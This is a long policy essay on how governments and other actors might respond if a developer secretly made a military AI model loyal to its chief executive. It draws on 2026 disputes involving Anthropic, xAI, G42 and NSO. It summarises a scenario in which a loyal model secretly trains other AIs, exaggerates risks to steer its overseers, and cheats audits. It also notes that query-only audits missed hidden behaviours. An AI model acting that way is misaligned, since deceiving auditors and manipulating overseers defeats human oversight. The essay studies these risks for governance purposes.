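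Joel Thayer, who supported the government in the D.C. Circuit, makes its practical case well in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He agrees that national security can't end judicial review, but he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Commanders do need to know whether a tool will work before they rely on it in combat.

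Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had been worried about threats such as foreign sabotage, whereas Anthropic was an American company that was open about the limits it built in. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

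The Pentagon's need for reliable tools seems a better reason to change suppliers than to call the old one a security threat. In the California case, the government answered that ordinary purchasing rules wouldn't keep Claude out of subcontractors' work. Lin replied that this problem wasn't in Michael's memo and that the ordinary rules restrict subcontracts too.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The National Law Review advises contractors that the designation under the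 2018 law remains in force until a court or the Pentagon changes it.

### Would these laws reach a secret loyalty?

Anthropic had been open about its restrictions, so the courts had to decide whether motive mattered. In the invented case, the chief executive hides what he is doing. He is a "person", and a loyalty added in training changes the model's design in order to control how the model operates. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, the Pentagon wouldn't have to prove that he meant harm.

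A narrower reading of the law should cover this chief executive too. If the full court decided that the 2018 law required malice, a hidden loyalty to a private person would be strong evidence of it. Lin's reading of the 2010 law would also cover him, if a judge accepted that an American executive could be an "adversary". The rehearing therefore matters much more to Anthropic than it would to him.

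Both laws refer to a risk, so officials could act on the leaked logs before anyone had found the loyalty in the model itself. Lin objected that the government had no concrete reason to suspect Anthropic of planning sabotage, but the logs would provide such a reason in the case of the invented chief executive's company. The government has already made the argument it would need, telling Lin by the summer that Anthropic might "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model" before delivery. This was speculation about Anthropic, but it closely describes what the invented chief executive ordered.

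However, one of Lin's findings could help him. Anthropic presented evidence that the Pentagon's tests before deployment were good enough to catch tampering, and the government offered nothing to contradict it. Those tests give a model realistic prompts and compare its behaviour with what the testers expect. They could miss tampering, because in the experiments described earlier, auditors who could only question a model failed to find what researchers had hidden in it. But the developer could still point to clean test results, and the government would need better technical evidence than it brought in 2026.

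An official would also have to want to use the law. The 2018 act allows the head of an agency to exclude a supplier but doesn't require it, so the secretary could read the logs and do nothing. A company that receives notice of an exclusion can challenge it in the D.C. Circuit, but the act provides no similar challenge for investors or army officers who think the secretary should have excluded a supplier.

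The majority's broad reading might help officials who wanted to seize power. Anthropic's chief scientist told the court that the company trains Claude to follow principles that include respect for political freedom. A model trained this way might refuse to help officials hold on to office illegally. If motive doesn't matter, a secretary could then call that training manipulation, exclude the developer and keep a rival whose model obeyed. The secretary would still have to claim that national security required the exclusion, but the April and September rulings suggest that judges might defer to that claim, especially in wartime.

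### The June order against two models

The government acted against Anthropic again in June, this time over the models it sold to the public. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 with safeguards that sent some risky requests to a weaker model. On June 11, according to press reports summarised in *Kayfable* (Alberto, 2026), Amazon's chief executive told the government about a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and also competes with it. Officials asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model, and the company reportedly answered that the problem was already known and that others had exaggerated it.

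The Commerce Department then used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to bar Anthropic from offering Fable 5 to any foreign national, including the company's own employees. On June 12 Anthropic withdrew the model for everyone to be sure of complying. The government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models in all, and both returned on July 1, according to an October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The Commerce Department's order came ten days after Executive Order 14409 called for a voluntary review of new models.

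The government may have had good reasons, but Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* notes that much was unclear at the time, including which officials acted, how serious the jailbreak was and how precisely the officials explained their concern to Anthropic. Programmable Mutter's *What the Anthropic fight says about AI regulation* presents the order as one example of a wider problem, which is that export controls give an administration great discretion over technology companies.

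The June order does show that the government can act quickly. The Pentagon gave itself six months to phase out Claude, but the Commerce Department got a new commercial model off the market in about a day. Such an order would have less effect on a military model in the invented case, because most people using it on a classified American network would be US citizens. It could still cut off much of the developer's income, which might persuade the board to dismiss the chief executive.

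### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

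This inquiry is useful evidence because it includes OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the Pentagon. An inquiry like it could also matter in the invented case, because the commission can demand a company's internal records without relying on the military, and a developer that sold secretly loyal models as trustworthy products might well be deceiving its customers. But subpoenas are an early step, and the president can now dismiss commissioners who go further than he likes.

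### Would an ally get the same treatment?

Hours after Hegseth's announcement in February, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI's contracts include limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons similar to those Anthropic had wanted. TheZvi argues in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk* that the Pentagon had compromised on principles it claimed it would never give up.

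In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and said officials disliked Anthropic partly because it hadn't supported Trump. He was writing about a competitor, so his account warrants some caution. If he was right about the safeguards, OpenAI had in effect accepted the Pentagon's terms; otherwise, the Pentagon had accepted limits from OpenAI after punishing Anthropic for similar ones. In either case, a developer could avoid punishment by staying on good terms with officials.

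The government's treatment of Anthropic also changed when it wanted to use Mythos. By April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, the White House was discussing working with Anthropic on Mythos. According to news reports that Lin cited, the NSA and NASA were already starting to use it. Officials could apparently call a company a security risk in one part of the government and work with it in another. They might likewise announce a penalty for a developer caught in a power grab while keeping the model they needed.

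Some evidence suggests that friendlier companies face pressure too. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, according to the October Lawfare article, and it received a subpoena like Anthropic's. These measures were mild, however, and the government didn't have to force OpenAI to limit the release because the company agreed to do so.

The principles officials said they were defending are a better reason to expect action against an ally. Hegseth objected to "unelected tech executives" deciding the fate of the armed forces. Michael welcomed the September ruling because it would keep private companies out of the chain of command. A chief executive who secretly made the army's model obey him would be going much further than Anthropic did, and officials who sincerely held these views should be furious even if he were an ally. But they expressed these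 views about a company they were already fighting, which makes their sincerity harder to judge. Any officials who had known about the secret loyalty would also have to decide whether to expose themselves.

The events of 2026 show that the government can punish a developer it relies on, but they are much weaker evidence of what it would do for a developer it wanted to protect. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, but he was describing contract terms that the company had demanded openly. The dispute involved no secret attempt to control the armed forces and no officials suspected of helping with one. Most of the punishment also fell on a single company that had argued with the administration in public. The government also had little to hide. It filed its whole administrative record on the California court's public docket, so Lin could compare Michael's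 memo with his emails. She could not have done so if the Pentagon had classified its dealings with Anthropic and successfully claimed the state-secrets privilege over them.

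## When would officials protect the developer, punish it or take over its project?

The officials who punished Anthropic gave up a model that soldiers were using, but they had little to hide and had already fallen out with the company. In the invented case, officials might have to expose their colleagues and act against a friend. A simple comparison of what officials stand to lose shows how much difference that could make.

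### The costs of acting and of doing nothing

Officials who have read the leaked logs can enforce the law against the developer or leave it alone. Enforcing it costs them:

- L, the capability they lose while the model is out of service
- S, the harm to themselves if an investigation exposes their own part in the scheme
- A, the loss of an ally, such as a chief executive who supports the president

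If they do nothing, the power grab may succeed. Call the chance of that p and the officials' own loss from it H, so their expected loss is p times H. They also face public blame, B. Officials protect the developer when

L + S + A > pH + B

The numbers below are purely illustrative. In every row L is 40, A is 10, H is 300 and B is 20.

| Situation | p | S | Cost of enforcing | Cost of doing nothing | Choice |
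| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The power grab looks unlikely to succeed | 0.1 | 10 | 60 | 50 | Protect |
| It looks more likely to succeed | 0.2 | 10 | 60 | 80 | Punish |
| Officials are also complicit | 0.2 | 40 | 90 | 80 | Protect |

Officials switch from protecting to punishing when p passes about 13% if S is 10, or about 23% if S is 40. Complicit officials would therefore tolerate a much greater danger before acting, even if a successful power grab would hurt them just as much.

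H might be lower, because it measures what the officials would lose rather than what the country would lose. An official may have little to fear if the chief executive has promised them a good job afterwards. If H were only 100, officials would lose 40 by doing nothing at p = 0.2, and they would protect the developer even with S at 10.

The harm officials would suffer if their role became public (S) is a reason to protect the developer only if doing nothing keeps that role hidden. If reporters are likely to find out anyway, officials will suffer that harm whatever they choose, and a failed cover-up would add to it. A second leak that named the officials could therefore make enforcement more likely.

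Officials may also be able to punish the chief executive without losing the model. If they could arrest him and keep a safe version running, L might fall to 10. The total loss from enforcing would then be 30, and they would punish him even at p = 0.1. L should also fall as the army brings in other models, which took seven months in Claude's case. Officials might reasonably wait, but the secret loyalty could spread to more systems in the meantime.

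The comparison also assumes that enforcement works. If it only cut the power grab's chance of success from 0.2 to 0.1, officials who enforced the law would lose 60 by doing so and still face an expected loss of 30. Their total of 90 would be more than the 80 they would expect to lose by doing nothing. Officials might therefore be less likely to punish a power grab that had gone too far to stop easily than one at an early stage.

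Nobody could measure these quantities in a real scandal, and few officials would try. Many would enforce the law because that is their job, and the formula can count that motive only as an added disadvantage of doing nothing. The formula is still useful for working out which facts would change officials' minds.

### Officials who disagree

The costs fall on different officials, though the comparison so far has treated them as one person. Commanders would lose the model, while the president would lose the ally and take most of the blame. S would fall only on those who knew about the order. A career prosecutor might lose nothing by bringing charges. The outcome therefore depends heavily on which official decides.

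A decision about computer chips shows how the White House can settle such a disagreement. In July 2026 the Commerce Department gave the United Arab Emirates (UAE) much freer access to advanced American AI chips. Bureaucratic fights inside the administration had stalled the exports until then, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*. The administration went ahead even though the department's own career staff had warned against the change, as Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access* reported.

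The staff's warnings didn't change the decision, but they became public 12 days after it was announced. In the invented case, dissenting staff might also fail to persuade the president but still increase public blame for protecting the developer. They could do so only by describing their objections without revealing secrets.

### A coup that officials don't believe in

Officials could also protect a developer because they honestly think there is nothing to punish. Alex Kastner explored this possibility in October 2025, in the scenario he wrote for the AI Futures Project. He made four main assumptions:

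- Developers can give their AIs the goals they want.
- It is harder to check what goals an AI has.
- One company and one country have a commanding lead.
- The company's chief executive is hungry for power.

Kastner acknowledged a tension between the first two. If a developer can't tell what goals its AI has, it will struggle to know whether training worked, so its chief executive can't be sure that the AI is loyal to him rather than using him.

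In the story, the chief executive of a company called OpenBrain has a model that never refuses a request and doesn't log its conversations with him. In August 2027 he has copies of it secretly train the company's other AIs to serve him. He gets the copies the access they need by telling a few compliant employees that he is investigating spies.

The president then creates an oversight committee of officials and company representatives, and the chief executive loses his special access. But the next model is already loyal to him. It exaggerates the risks to dissuade the committee's more ambitious members from seeking more control. Its successor helps persuade the government to merge the country's AI projects under OpenBrain.

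The heads of rival companies suspect him and demand that their own AIs examine OpenBrain's, and the government agrees. OpenBrain's AI recognises the tests and cheats, so it passes. When the rivals still object, officials attribute their suspicions to envy and conspiracy thinking. They also find it unthinkable to stop using the most powerful AI during a close race with China.

These officials believe that p is close to zero, but it is actually close to one. They also have no reason to expect much blame, because nobody outside has proof. A modest L would lead them to protect the company even if none of them were corrupt, and the race makes L look enormous.

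The scenario also shows how the suspect can influence the officials' estimate of p, since the committee takes advice from the AI it is supposed to oversee. A present-day developer couldn't manipulate officials so skilfully, but it could still supply most of the technical evidence, recommend the tests and describe the alternatives as worse than they are. Officials could reduce this risk by getting advice from people who don't work for the developer and don't hope to. They would also need tools other than the suspect model to analyse the evidence.

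The project's small team guessed that the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator was between 2% and 20%, assuming humanity avoids a takeover by AI itself. They thought the figure would be higher if it included small groups. The guess covers the whole chain of events, including whether any chief executive tries at all, so it isn't an estimate of p, the chance that an attempt succeeds after exposure if officials do nothing.

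Kastner's rivals also have less evidence than the newspaper in the invented case, because they have suspicions but no leaked order. Credible logs should raise officials' estimate of p and the blame for ignoring it, so the scenario is better evidence of how officials might dismiss a rumour than of how they would respond to an exposure.

One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked what would happen if two or three companies had about equally capable models. The scenario would then be much less convincing, because rivals would have a better chance of catching the AI cheating and officials could switch to another model. The same reader asked what would happen if a president, rather than the chief executive, were seeking power. Kastner's closing notes allow for that possibility. A president would be harder to stop because he or she would control the prosecutors.

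Another reader asked why the story rules out cooperation with China. The reply on the blog was that leaders would probably be too optimistic about winning a race, or wouldn't trust China to keep a deal, but that an agreement wasn't hopeless. If an agreement slowed both countries down, officials would find it easier to punish a developer, because they could put its model aside for a few months without fearing that China would overtake them.

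### Does a race always favour protection?

Another difficulty with the race in Kastner's story is that a country with a commanding lead has time to pause while experts examine the model. His officials must either think the race is closer than it is or be unwilling to lose any of their lead. Both are plausible mistakes, especially if the developer keeps telling them that the race is close.

A close race would raise L. If it doubled L to 80, officials would protect the developer until p reached about 27%. But a close race should also raise H, because an army that relies on a model loyal to someone else could find it useless or even harmful during a war. If H also doubled, to 600, the threshold would return to about 13%.

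When officials cite China as a reason to leave a suspect model alone, somebody should ask what China could do if the model turned out to be disloyal. Officials may neglect this question because the loss of a working model is immediate and obvious, while its disloyalty might never matter.

### Taking control instead

Besides protecting or punishing the developer, officials could use the scandal to take over its project. They would keep most of the capability, remove the chief executive and gain a powerful tool for themselves.

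Suppose that officials who take over the project lose 10 in capability because some engineers quit, 10 from losing their ally, and 60 from lawsuits and public opposition. They avoid S because they control the investigation. If they value control of the project at 40, their net loss is 40, which is less than they would lose by protecting or punishing the developer in every row of the table.

Stronger resistance would change that. If opposition to a takeover cost officials 90 instead of 60, the net cost of takeover would be 70. Officials with little to hide would then protect the developer at p = 0.1 and punish it at p = 0.2, as before. But complicit officials would still prefer takeover at p = 0.2, because punishment would cost them 90 and protection 80. These figures are also invented, but they show why officials who need to control an investigation might find takeover especially attractive.

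In 2026 the US government considered several ways to gain more control over AI companies. When Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, Rozenshtein (2026) concluded in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the legality of using the Act depended on exactly what the government demanded. The Act might help officials demand a model, but making a company supply a model gives them much less control than running the company would.

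Ownership might give officials more lasting influence. On June 5 President Trump said the government might take stakes in AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). He said the aim was to give the public a share of the profits. Reuters' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* (2026) describes proposals that include putting government representatives on company boards.

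Officials also disagreed about government stakes in AI companies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted any shares to go into a kind of sovereign wealth fund (Semafor, *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes*). In September the Pentagon's Emil Michael opposed both nationalisation and partial ownership, saying in an interview, "We don't want government to get in the middle" (BOL News, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*). Such stakes were plausible because the government had already taken 10% of the chipmaker Intel.

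None of these proposals was a plan to seize a project, but a scandal would weaken a developer's bargaining position, and officials might offer it a lenient settlement in return for shares or board seats. They could then truthfully announce that the chief executive had left and that the public owned part of the company.

Owning part of the company might make it harder for the government to impose further remedies. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that a stake in OpenAI would give the government an interest in whether to limit the release of its models. Kalash's *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* warns about governments that are shareholders, customers and regulators at once. It recommends putting the shares in a separate fund with limited voting rights and keeping the fund's managers away from regulatory decisions. That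 would reduce the temptation to protect the company but make the stake much less useful to officials who wanted control.

A temporary takeover could be a real remedy if the chief executive is a suspect and the board is loyal to him, because it would stop his attempt to gain power. Somebody else would have to secure the weights and keep him away from the next model, and officials may be the only people who can do that quickly.

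If officials took over the project, the result would depend on what they did with the model. They would have to remove the model's existing loyalty, and they might fail, as the committee does in Kastner's story when it restricts the chief executive without noticing whom the AI serves. They could also keep the mechanism and make the model loyal to themselves. If they then used it to stay in office illegally, exposing the company's leaders would have made a second power grab easier. A fixed end date for the takeover, approval by Congress and inspections by people outside the executive branch would make such abuse less likely.

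### When the security chief chairs the company

The UAE's leading AI company, G42, is chaired by the country's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who is also the president's brother (Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting*). He also chairs the council that sets Abu Dhabi's AI policy, which was still meeting under him in October (The National's *Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council meets to review AI* (2026)). G42 is known more for its computing infrastructure than for frontier models. Nobody appears to have accused him or the company of attempting a power grab, and the case is relevant here only because he holds all these positions at once.

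Combining them wouldn't protect everyone at the company. If a G42 engineer secretly made a model loyal to himself, the chairman would be among the people most at risk. The chairman could order an investigation as head of the company and call on the security services. H would be high and S low, so punishment would probably be quick, though perhaps not public.

The result would be different if, hypothetically, the evidence pointed to the person in charge. That person would risk exposure, lose influence over the company and also advise the state on whether the matter threatened its security. S and A could then outweigh almost anything else. The president could still step in, but he would be investigating his brother. Because the UAE is a federation of monarchies, its rulers could also use AI to strengthen their hold on power without breaking the law, so it might be hard to tell when a power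 grab had begun.

The UAE has already kept G42 away from one foreign inquiry. In July 2024 its ambassador in Washington "personally intervened" to stop congressional staff from meeting the company, according to an unnamed committee spokesperson quoted in WebJosh's *UAE blocks meetings between AI firm G42 and U.S. congressional staffers*. The staff were examining whether American technology could reach China through G42. The obstacle was minor, since a government has no duty to arrange such meetings, but it shows how easily a government can use diplomacy to protect a company from scrutiny.

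The United States has a stronger means of pressure because G42 depends on American chips. The July rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), lets two Emirati AI companies receive these chips without a licence. If the companies don't become American by April 6, 2027, they must apply to keep that exemption. *Will G42 become a US company?* (EnterpriseAM, 2026) identifies them as G42 and its cloud division, Core42, and reports that export-control experts don't know what becoming American would require. It might mean registering in a US state or selling a majority of the shares.

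American officials, however, would also have to weigh what they could lose. The UAE fought alongside the United States against Iran. It has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Microsoft owns part of G42. In January 2025, four days before President Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Trump later reported receiving $263 million from the sale, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*.

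House Oversight Democrats (2026) asked for an investigation into whether such interests influenced an earlier chip decision. The White House denies any conflict of interest, and the war gives it a separate reason to favour the UAE. Under either explanation, A would be high for an American president deciding whether to act against G42.

Some of the advice American officials received about G42 came from someone who had helped the company satisfy them. Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that a CIA operative first investigated G42's links with China and then spent months advising Tahnoon on how to win Washington's trust. This may have been good policy, since G42 removed Chinese technology from its systems. But if officials later had to judge an accusation against the company, they would need at least one adviser who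 hadn't helped it win their trust.

If credible evidence appeared before April, the Commerce Department could refuse to renew G42's approval without having to revoke it. If American investors had bought most of the company by then, US courts and prosecutors would have more power over it, but its new owners could lobby in Washington to protect their investment.

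## Who else could act, and what would make them harder to block?

If the president's officials decide to protect the developer, any remedy has to come from somebody who doesn't take orders from them. In the invented case, that could be Congress, a state, a private plaintiff, a foreign regulator or someone inside the company. The times below are rough guesses based on comparable cases.

| Who | What they could do | What could get in the way | Likely time |
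| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Congress | Subpoena records, hold hearings, cut off money | Secrecy and vetoes | Weeks for a hearing, years for a court fight over government records |
| State attorneys general | Sue or prosecute under state law | Evidence in federal hands | Months to start, years to finish |
| Investors, customers and others | Sue for damages or an injunction | Government claims of secrecy, or attempts to end the suit | About six years in the best-known case |
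| European Commission | Demand documents, impose fines, restrict sales | The exclusion for military systems and pressure from Washington | About half a year to open a case |
| The board | Dismiss the chief executive | Pressure from investors and the president | Days |
| Staff and outside assessors | Report what they find | Secrecy agreements, redactions and dismissal | Days or weeks |

### Congress

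Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They take over the committees in January and have promised to investigate AI companies.

A congressional committee can subpoena the developer's logs and question its chief executive under oath. It would have more trouble compelling any defence officials named in the logs. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute people who defy a subpoena, so the committee might have to sue instead. A House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, President Trump's former White House lawyer, in April 2019, and he didn't testify until June 2021.

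Congress could also forbid the army to spend money on the model, but a complicit president would veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If everybody voted, Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. They would also need 11 Republican senators to convict the president after an impeachment. Lawmakers could improve their chances by adding the ban to the annual defence bill, which few members want to fail. Trump vetoed that year's defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.

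Public anger can produce majorities that large. On December 2, 2026, the Senate unanimously passed a bill about the Justice Department's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, a day after the House passed it by 419 votes to 4. The White House looked for one Republican senator willing to object but found none, according to Freedom Bunker's *Senate Sends Epstein Files Act II To Trump Unanimously* (2026). An earlier law had forced the department to release about 3.5 million pages, but it gave nobody the right to sue over the roughly 2.5 million that stayed secret. The new bill would let victims and state attorneys general sue, and would let any member of Congress read the unredacted files within seven days. The White House wouldn't say whether Trump would sign it.

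Congress could pass a similar law about the government's records on frontier AI models before any scandal begins. The Epstein bill removes several privileges, such as the one for internal deliberations, but apparently not the state-secrets privilege, so the new law would have to remove that one too. Letting every member read test results for a military system in use would be riskier than opening old criminal files, so Congress might limit access to the intelligence and armed services committees. Their members, however, would be less free to tell the public what they had read.

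In 2023 Ashley Deeks proposed a rule that would apply earlier, requiring approval from senior officials and notice to Congress for the riskiest national-security uses of AI. Covert operations already have a similar rule. The president must sign a written finding and inform the intelligence committees before one begins. But a complicit president might ignore such a rule. In January 1986 Ronald Reagan signed a finding for the Iran arms sales that told the CIA not to inform Congress. Investigators later obtained that document, although Reagan's national security adviser, John Poindexter, had torn up an earlier finding.

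### State attorneys general

State attorneys general enforce state laws on fraud, hacking and corporate conduct, and the president can't dismiss them. OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California. In October 2025 the attorneys general of those two states made OpenAI accept conditions on safety and governance before they agreed not to oppose its restructuring.

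The Trump administration has tried to limit state action on AI. On December 11, 2025, the president signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It required the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy of minimal regulation. The Commerce Department had to identify "onerous" state laws, and states with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. About $21 billion in total is at stake, according to Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026). The order also required the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs.

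A president can't repeal a state law, so this order relies on lawsuits, grants and persuasion, which can be enough. Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump’s AI ‘framework’ order* (2026) reported that the White House sent a memo in February saying it was "categorically opposed" to a Utah bill. The bill would have made frontier developers publish safety plans, report certain incidents and protect whistleblowers. In April xAI sued Colorado over its law against discrimination by AI systems. The Justice Department moved to join the suit two weeks later, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). Colorado replaced the law with a milder one in May, before any judge had ruled.

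By late November the administration still had no statute overriding state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the order, a set of recommendations to Congress and a proposed FTC statement. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, disputes that the FTC has any power to override state law.

The order would be a small obstacle in the invented case, because the task force challenges AI laws and a state could charge the chief executive under a fraud law that has nothing to do with AI. Evidence would be a bigger problem. Federal agencies can generally refuse state court subpoenas, so the prosecutors would have to rely on the company's records and staff. The company might also get the case moved to federal court by arguing that it had acted under federal officers. State prosecutors would still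 run the case there, but the argument over where to hold it could take months.

The order could do more harm before a scandal, by discouraging states from passing the reporting and whistleblower laws that might reveal one. Congress could prevent that by guaranteeing that states may go further than federal law. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most capable AI systems, would originally have stopped states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Even the original bill would have preserved general laws, such as those against fraud.

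Companies might then face 50 different sets of rules, which is the administration's main complaint and a burden for small firms. Most attorneys general are also elected, and some might charge an unpopular chief executive on thin evidence. But if the president were complicit, an ambitious prosecutor from the other party might be the person most likely to bring charges. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won new attorney general offices in five states in November, including Texas, where SpaceX has its headquarters.

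### When the government takes the company's side in court

In June 2026 the Justice Department asked a court to throw out a lawsuit against xAI, partly because the military used its model, Grok. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had sued in April over 69 gas turbines that power an xAI data centre in Southaven, Mississippi, saying the company was running them without the air permits that the Clean Air Act requires. The government replied that Grok had helped American forces use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours (Paddison, 2026, *Trump's Justice Department urges court to throw out pollution lawsuit*). Erika Kranz, a lawyer at Harvard, wrote that the government had never before intervened in this kind of suit to ask a court to dismiss claims against a private company.

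The Clean Air Act lets private people sue polluters. But the Justice Department's third-ranking official, Stanley Woodward, said the executive had "ultimate responsibility" for enforcing federal law. Musk had given more to Trump's presidential campaign than any other donor (Daly and Condon, 2026, *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit*). The military argument could still be sincere, since the Pentagon was relying on Grok in a war.

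On October 19 Judge Debra Brown let the federal government join the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI but refused to dismiss it. She wrote that Congress had meant people to be able to sue even if governments declined to act "for whatever reason" (Mississippi Today, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, 2026). She also found the national-security concerns irrelevant (Truthout, *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*). A week later the government still argued in a filing that it could end the suit (Lyskawa, *DOJ Says US Can Ax NAACP Suit Over X.AI Pollution*, 2026). On October 30 Brown rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case.

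This is the clearest known attempt by the government to shield a frontier AI developer from a private lawsuit, and it hasn't worked so far. But the government argued about who may enforce the law. It didn't claim that the evidence was secret, and it described Grok's work in Iran quite openly. In a suit about the loyalty of a military model, the government would probably also claim privilege. The NAACP also hadn't stopped the turbines after six months, and Mississippi's regulator had let xAI run some of them for another five months.

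Congress could write a similar right to sue into a law against secret loyalties, so customers wouldn't have to wait for a federal prosecutor. They would still have to show that the loyalty had harmed them, which might be difficult before the model acted on it. The government would probably repeat its argument that such suits intrude on the president's power, and the Supreme Court, which expanded that power in *Slaughter*, might accept it.

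Shareholders can already sue, but some companies can restrict that right. Texas lets a listed company require shareholders to own as much as 3% of its stock before they can sue on its behalf. Tesla, another Musk company, adopted that limit in 2025. At a company worth $2 trillion, roughly SpaceX's value after it went public in June, 3% would be $60 billion. Lawmakers could exempt claims of serious wrongdoing from the limit, though lawyers would then try to present every claim as serious wrongdoing.

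If the government did claim the state-secrets privilege, a stricter law on how judges review such claims could help. Senator Edward Kennedy and several colleagues introduced the State Secrets Protection Act in 2008. It would have required judges to examine the disputed evidence itself and look for an unclassified substitute before dismissing a case. A Senate committee approved the bill that year and a House committee approved a similar one in 2009, but Congress has never enacted any version. The Bush administration objected that the Constitution leaves these decisions to the executive. The reform would still be useful against a complicit president because the president can't fire federal judges, although the judges would need officials to give them the complete file.

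### How WhatsApp sued a company that Israel protected

A foreign government's protection is easier to overcome in an American court. NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells governments spyware called Pegasus. In 2019 WhatsApp, which Meta owns, sued NSO in California for using WhatsApp to attack about 1,400 phones. NSO said it shared the legal immunity of the governments it worked for. An appeals court disagreed in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear NSO's appeal in January 2023.

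Israel had meanwhile taken some of the potential evidence in July 2020, when officials seized documents from NSO's offices under a gag order that kept the seizure secret. *Israel Maneuvered to Prevent Disclosure of State Secrets* (Rueckert and Pfenniger, 2024) revealed this from leaked Justice Ministry files. The Wire explains that Israel feared the American court would make NSO produce sensitive documents. The ministry denied interfering in the case, according to Ynet's *'Israeli government took extraordinary measures to frustrate lawsuit'*.

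NSO lost WhatsApp's lawsuit despite the seizure. In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled that the company had broken American hacking law. She also granted WhatsApp's request for sanctions because NSO had repeatedly failed to produce evidence, most importantly Pegasus's source code, as Engadget's *Judge finds spyware-maker NSO Group liable for attacks on WhatsApp users* reported. In May 2025 a jury awarded Meta $444,719 for its losses and $167,254,000 to punish NSO, according to Engadget's *Meta wins more than $167 million in damages from spyware maker*.

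In October 2025 Hamilton found the punitive award excessive and cut it to nine times Meta's losses, or about $4 million (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). That left a total of about $4.4 million, a small fraction of the original award. She also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users. NSO has appealed the injunction.

In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Judge Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt for new attacks, described in Meta's *Fighting Spyware* (2026). Hamilton refused on October 16. *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reports that WhatsApp had relied on one engineer's statement and withheld details of how he had linked 23 accounts to NSO. WhatsApp feared teaching spyware makers how to avoid detection, and Apple had dropped its suit against NSO in 2024 over a similar worry. Plaintiffs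 in the invented case could have the same difficulty if they found the secret loyalty with a test they wanted to keep using.

The case suggests that some victims of an American developer should sue outside the United States. An American judge owes far more deference to a secrecy claim by the US government than to one by Israel, and judges abroad likewise owe more deference to their own governments than to the US government. If Washington stopped the developer from sending its records to a foreign court, the judge there could hold their absence against the company, as Hamilton did with NSO. A foreign judgment would matter only if the developer had money or customers in that country.

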